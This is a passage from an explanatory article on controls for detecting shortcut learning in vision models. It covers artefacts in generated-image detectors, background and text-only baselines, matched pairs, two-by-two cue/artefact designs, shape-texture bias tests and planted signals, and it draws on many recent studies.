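Once researchers know about an artefact, they can try to make it equally common in both classes, but a partial correction may leave a trace of its own. For example, developers often compress training images at random qualities, which makes photographs and generated pictures more alike. But Grommelt and colleagues point out that the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated pictures only once, and a detector could learn that difference.

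Matching the format and size of real and generated images leaves other differences between them. In GenImage, the photographs come from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. Grommelt and colleagues also warn that some generators add an invisible fingerprint to their images. A detector that relied on this fingerprint would fail on generators that don't add one.

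A stricter approach, called aligned training, makes each generated picture from a photograph, usually by passing the photograph through an autoencoder like Stable Diffusion's and using the rebuilt version. The two pictures have the same content, size and format, so the main remaining difference is the trace left by the autoencoder. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that this creates a new problem, which they call artifact bias. All the generated examples carry the same narrow kind of trace, so a detector can succeed in training by recognising that trace alone.

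Many diffusion models use an autoencoder to produce the final picture, so the trace is good evidence that a picture came from one of them. GANs make pictures differently, so Li, Yang and colleagues compared DDA, an earlier detector trained only on autoencoder pairs, with a detector also trained on a second kind of pair. To make the second kind, they shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and restored it with SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens small pictures. The table shows average accuracy on nine GANs and nine other generators, mostly diffusion models.

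| Pretrained network | Training pairs | GANs | Diffusion group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | Autoencoder only | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2, large | Autoencoder and SRGAN | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DINOv3, large | Autoencoder only | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| DINOv3, large | Autoencoder and SRGAN | 94.1% | 95.1% |

With DINOv2, the detector trained only on autoencoder pairs scored 97.8% on images from Stable Diffusion XL but 48.1% on images from StyleGAN-XL. An evaluator who tested only diffusion models would have concluded that the detector could recognise generated images in general. Adding the SRGAN pairs narrowed the gap between the two groups of generators from 17.5 points to 2.4.

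The new pairs account for only part of the improvement, which was less consistent when they were simply mixed into the training set. To get the results in the table, Li, Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train a separate model on each kind of pair, then trained another component to combine them. They attribute the weaker result from mixing to conflict between the two kinds of pair, with each pulling the weights in a different direction. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the average cosine similarity between the two sets of weight changes was 0.015, which suggests that they were nearly unrelated, not opposed.

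The choice of pretrained network mattered about as much. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, raised accuracy on GANs from 72.5% to 89.2% when training used only autoencoder pairs. The narrow training data therefore limited the network with better features much less.

SRGAN is a GAN, so adding its pictures brought the training set closer to the GAN half of the test. The result shows that a detector can learn a second family of traces, but not that it would recognise a generator whose traces resemble neither family. Training on many more generators seems to help. Willi and colleagues tested a detector trained on pictures from 4,803 generators. Its average precision was 0.97 on CNNSpot and 0.99 on the test set released with the detector, but 0.87 on SynthCLIC.

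## Which controls show whether a model uses the cue or an artefact?

The strongest control changes the cue and the artefact independently and measures how much each one changes the model's answers. Evaluators also process every class in the same way, train baselines on the artefact alone, and compare pairs of images that differ only in the cue. Each of these simpler controls can rule out some explanations of a score, but most work only if the evaluator already suspects a particular artefact.

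### Identical processing for every class

An evaluator can remove many artefacts by processing images of every class in the same way. For the mazes whose file format revealed the answer, this means saving every image in one format. If the model's score then falls, it was probably using the difference in format, although the processing may also have damaged the cue. If the score stays the same, the model didn't depend on that difference, but it may still rely on another artefact.

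*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a repair of this kind. In one collection of photographs, the pictures of leopards had a dark line along the top edge. For a typical leopard picture, 89% of the evidence a small classifier used came from a border two pixels wide, which covered 23% of the area. Blanking out the border lowered accuracy on leopards to 10%. The researchers then trimmed 4% from every side of every picture, in all ten classes, and retrained the model. The border's share of the evidence fell to 17%, and most of the rest moved to the leopards' bodies and legs. Trimming only the leopards would have removed the line but could have left a new difference between the classes. The researchers had used the test set to help find the line, so the trimmed pictures were no longer a fully independent test.

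Similar controls apply to the parts of a single picture. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses grids in which most cells hold the same small image and a few hold a slightly different one. A model has to count the exceptions or give their positions. A change of size or typeface could reveal an exception, so when the two images are characters, they have the same font and font size. All the cells in a grid also have the same dimensions and padding rules. The researchers rejected fonts that lacked one of the characters, because a missing character can appear as an empty box. For pairs made by editing a picture, they checked each edit by eye and removed those that were almost invisible or too obvious.

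Two of ROSE's sets separate style from content. One uses the same emoji drawn by different companies, and the other uses different emoji drawn in one style. A human annotator solved 98.8% of all the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 92.2%, so the differences were visible. But a person checking by eye would miss very faint traces, such as those left by shrinking two files of different original sizes to fit the same cell.

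### Baselines that see only the artefact

An evaluator can test whether a dataset contains a shortcut by training a baseline on the suspected artefact alone. A simple version uses only the file type, dimensions and size in bytes. If it does better than chance, these properties contain information about the label. This doesn't show that the vision model uses that information. The model usually receives only pixels, so a difference between files can affect it only if it also affects the pixels.

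A background baseline classifies images with the object removed. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, fine-tuned six networks to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and no tumour. Blacking out everything outside the brain lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Asare also tested simple classifiers that used features from pretrained networks without fine-tuning. Yet these classifiers scored 84.1% to 88.5% using only the area outside the brain, compared with 91.5% to 93.8% on full images and 25% for guessing.

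The background therefore held a lot of information about the answer, perhaps because of how the dataset was put together. Of the 400 test scans without a tumour, 391 came from one earlier collection, while most of the tumour scans came from elsewhere. Blacking out the brain also leaves its outline, which can show the angle of the scan.

The fine-tuned networks lost little accuracy without the background, so they could classify the images without it, but they may still have used it when it was present. If the brain and the background both indicate the same label, a model that uses both may lose little accuracy when one is removed. This control also failed to reveal some differences between the networks, whose accuracy on a separate collection ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%.

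Background can also be a legitimate cue. *Beyond Classification* (2026) reports that in breast ultrasound pictures, background features separated the classes better than lesion features. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups, was 0.631 for the background and 0.250 for the lesion. The paper treats this as evidence of a shortcut, but radiologists use the shadow beneath a lesion as a diagnostic sign. If the lesion is cut out along its edge, the hole would also reveal its shape. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) fills the hole with the dataset's average background to stop an object's shape from leaking. Cutting a hole of the same shape and size from every picture would be safer.

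The wording of a question can give away the answer to a vision-language model, so the baseline gives the model the question without the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three, so it probably passed most of the 67 by lucky guesses.

The score without images needs a correction for chance, just as retention does. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) divides a model's above-chance accuracy without the image by its above-chance accuracy with it. Before this correction, one model appeared to keep 83% of its accuracy without images on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on MathVerse. After it, the figures were 27% and 66%, so the image mattered much more for BLINK.

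A text-only baseline can miss a shortcut if it hasn't trained on similar questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) repeatedly trained a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest. Training raised the model's score by 13.1 points on CV-Bench and 17.9 on VSI-Bench, two benchmarks with spatial questions. A fine-tuned vision model could learn the same patterns, so its baseline should be fine-tuned on the same questions, without the images.

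### Matched pairs that differ only in the cue

In a matched pair, two pictures differ only in the cue, and that difference changes the correct answer. For the mazes, the program could draw a solvable maze, then add one wall that blocks its only route, and save both pictures in the same format. The evaluator counts a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly for both pictures.

A model that relies on specks from JPEG compression gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it gets 50% of the pictures right but never both in a pair. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. A model that traces the walls and is right on 80% of pictures would get both right in 64% of pairs if its errors were independent.

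*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of original and edited pictures, in which the edit changed the number of parts of a familiar object, such as an animal's legs. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit. Testing only on the original pictures would have suggested that the model could count these parts fairly well.

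Such a result is convincing only if people can see the edit. In a similar test, *CounterCount* (2026), people chose the right count for 97.5% of altered images. Models averaged 53.8%, even when warned that some images were altered and told to count only what was visible.

Editing can also introduce a new artefact. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that detectors of edited images respond largely to a trace left by the editing tool's autoencoder. An evaluator should therefore put both pictures in a pair through the same tool, for example by making a harmless edit to the original.

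### Switching the cue and the artefact independently

Matched pairs show whether the cue affects the answer. A two-by-two design also measures the effect of the artefact. For the mazes, the evaluator draws equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable mazes and saves each one both with and without specks.

The table shows how often the three models from the earlier maze example answer "solvable". The mixed model uses specks for half the pictures and walls for the rest.

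| Model | Solvable, specks | Solvable, no specks | Unsolvable, specks | Unsolvable, no specks | Effect of walls | Effect of specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls only | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 60 points | 0 points |
| Specks only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 100 points |
| Mixed | 90% | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30 points | 50 points |

The evaluator measures the effect of the walls on the mixed model by comparing its answers on solvable and unsolvable mazes. With specks, the model answers "solvable" for 60% of unsolvable mazes and 90% of solvable ones. Without specks, the shares are 10% and 40%, so the effect of the walls is 30 points in both cases. Adding specks raises the share from 10% to 60% in unsolvable mazes and from 40% to 90% in solvable ones, an effect of 50 points. The specks therefore influence this model more than the walls do, which the evaluator could not tell from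 the model's 87.5% accuracy on the in-distribution test.

The effect of the specks also equals the difference between the mixed model's accuracy when the specks agree with the correct answer (90%) and when they disagree (40%). A model that couldn't read the mazes and ignored the specks would show no effect of mazes or specks. With 100 independent pictures in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for each of the mixed model's effects would extend about eight percentage points either way.

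The design doesn't test for artefacts that the evaluator didn't vary. It is also harder to build with photographs, because the evaluator has to separate things that the camera recorded together. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, did this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs, filling the holes and pasting other objects onto the backgrounds. From the backgrounds alone, six models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, even though there were a thousand classes.

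Models were less accurate on pasted objects that were less similar to the kind of object the background had originally contained. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar combinations than for the most similar. Pasting leaves artefacts such as hard edges, so comparing pasted pictures with one another is fairer than comparing them with the original photographs. The decline remained when Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

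### Shape against texture

A cue-conflict test uses only images in which two cues point to different answers. In the best-known version, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a bear with the texture of a clock. If a model gives the shape's class for n_s images and the texture's class for n_t, its shape bias is n_s/(n_s + n_t).

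Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict test is unreliable, partly because stylising the images damages both cues. People identified the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in 42%. A model's apparent preference may therefore depend on which cue is still recognisable.

The ratio also doesn't show how well a model uses either cue. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. The score can rise because a model gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

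Kim and colleagues' third objection is that the test lets a network trained on a thousand ImageNet classes choose from only a small set of them. If the network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't allowed, and its second is "cat", the evaluator records "cat" and may credit the network with recognising a cat's shape. Standard convolutional networks identified 20% of shapes and 30% of textures with the restricted set, but only 4% of shapes and 21% of textures with all the classes available.

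Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents the cues separately. It covers ten classes, such as hourglasses, that people recognise mainly by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, that they recognise mainly by texture. The shape images show white outlines on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

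The new score uses the model's full ranking of classes. If the correct class has rank rᵢ for image i, the sensitivity to a cue over N images is

S = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

A first place counts as 1, a second as 1/2 and a hundredth as 1/100. Shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, so the earlier finding of a strong texture preference may be due in large part to the old test's images and scoring.

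The repair changes what the test measures, because a model that recognises an outline on its own may not follow the outline when the texture disagrees. White outlines are also an unfamiliar style for many networks, which could lower their shape scores. Kim and colleagues support the new test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected from various training methods, which is weaker evidence than an independent check.

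*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests models on images in which object and texture agree, images in which they conflict, and versions with one of them weakened or removed. For the conflicting images, it reports both accuracy and how often the model chooses the texture's class. This distinguishes a model that follows texture from one that recognises neither cue.

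### Position in the picture and position in the scene

A cue can mislead a model without being an artefact. In a photograph, nearer objects often look larger and sit lower in the frame, so it is usually sensible to judge distance from these cues. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests how far models depend on them by applying a two-by-two design to computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and other solids on a flat floor.

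Each question asks whether a statement about the scene is true. The statements cover five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and fits (one object could pass between two others). Each relation has a simple cue in the flat picture. For "fits", the cue is whether the gap is wider in pixels than the object. Dan balanced the questions so that true and false statements were equally common and the cue was right for exactly half of each.

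Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all general-purpose models at low reasoning effort, were 18 to 37 points more accurate when the cue was right than when it was misleading. For two relations, "between" and "touching", the questions with a misleading cue were also difficult in other ways. Excluding these relations reduced the gap to 7 to 29 points.

The calculation used for the mazes also works for Dan's medium-difficulty results on "fits". The table shows accuracy on each group of 30 questions, and how much the true widths and the pixel widths changed the models' answers.

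| Model | Cue right, fits | Cue right, doesn't fit | Cue wrong, fits | Cue wrong, doesn't fit | Effect of true widths | Effect of pixel widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 83% | 68 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 100% | 20% | 47% | 32 points | 65 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 90% | 57% | 43% | 45 points | 45 points |

Pixel widths influenced GPT-5.5 about twice as much as true widths did, while Opus 5.5 was influenced about twice as much by true widths. These effects are uncertain by about 15 points either way. Higher reasoning effort reduced the effect of pixel widths by 15 to 22 points, though for Gemini the reduction could be due to chance.

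Questions with a misleading cue might simply be harder. Dan adjusted for several sources of difficulty, including hidden objects and how close each case was to the borderline, but gaps of 24 to 56 points remained for "fits". When given the objects' floor positions and exact definitions of the relations, the models answered at least 99% of all questions correctly. They could apply the rules, so the main problem was working out the layout from the picture.

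Ordinary photographs hide this weakness because the misleading cue is usually right. When Dan placed the solids at random, the cues for the four relations other than "closer" were right for 82% to 99% of statements. In 85.3% of the depth questions on CV-Bench's photographs, the object lower in the frame was the nearer one. In 80.2% of the distance questions, the object closer to a reference object in the picture was also closer to it in the scene.

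Across all five relations at medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 96% of the time when the cue was right and 61% when it was wrong. It therefore averaged 78.5% on balanced questions, but it would score about 91% if the cue were right 85.3% of the time. On the photographs themselves, the three models scored between 90.3% and 98.2%. Yet when the cue was misleading, their accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower on depth questions and 19 to 48 points lower on distance questions.

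A gap of this kind doesn't prove that a model relies on a cue too much. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) found that on CV-Bench's depth questions, a Qwen model followed height in the frame 84.9% of the time, exactly as often as that cue was right. In a small test with objects on pedestals, where height in the frame was misleading, Dan's three models each answered 15 or 16 of the 16 questions correctly. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for distance. GPT-5.5's answers correlated with the cue at 0.79, while the cue correlated with the truth at only 0.60.

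### Planted signals

An evaluator can test an evaluation by adding a signal whose effect is known in advance. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) did this for a system that reads chest X-rays, using 1,400 artificial images with 14 possible labels. For seven labels, chosen beforehand, the program drew a visible blob when the label applied, while the other seven had no visible sign.

The researchers trained and tested a classifier on these pictures with the same code they used for real X-rays. On 350 new pictures, the classifier's mean AUC was 0.917 for labels with a blob (lowest 0.866) and 0.533 for labels without one (highest 0.620).

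The results make two problems unlikely, at least in this code. Scores near 0.5 for the blob labels would have suggested a fault in the training or scoring, and high scores for the empty labels would have suggested a leak, such as copies of the test pictures in the training set. But the blobs were easy to see, so the test doesn't show whether the system could detect a faint signal. Planting progressively fainter blobs would show where detection begins to fail.

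The planted blobs also don't show what the classifier uses in real X-rays, where its mean AUROC was 0.729. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy argue that it learned anatomy there, because it did best on easily visible conditions such as fluid in the lungs (0.849) and worst on small nodules (0.643). But an artefact such as the patient's position during the scan could also produce some of this pattern.

Planting an artefact instead of a cue tests whether the controls can catch a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* takes pictures of clothing and adds coloured patches, distinctive backgrounds or colour tints that correlate with the class. It then tests the trained models on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. A developer could do the same for mazes by fine-tuning one copy of the model on pictures with a large red dot in the corner of every solvable maze. Almost any model would learn to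 use the dot, so a two-by-two test that found no effect of it would probably be faulty.
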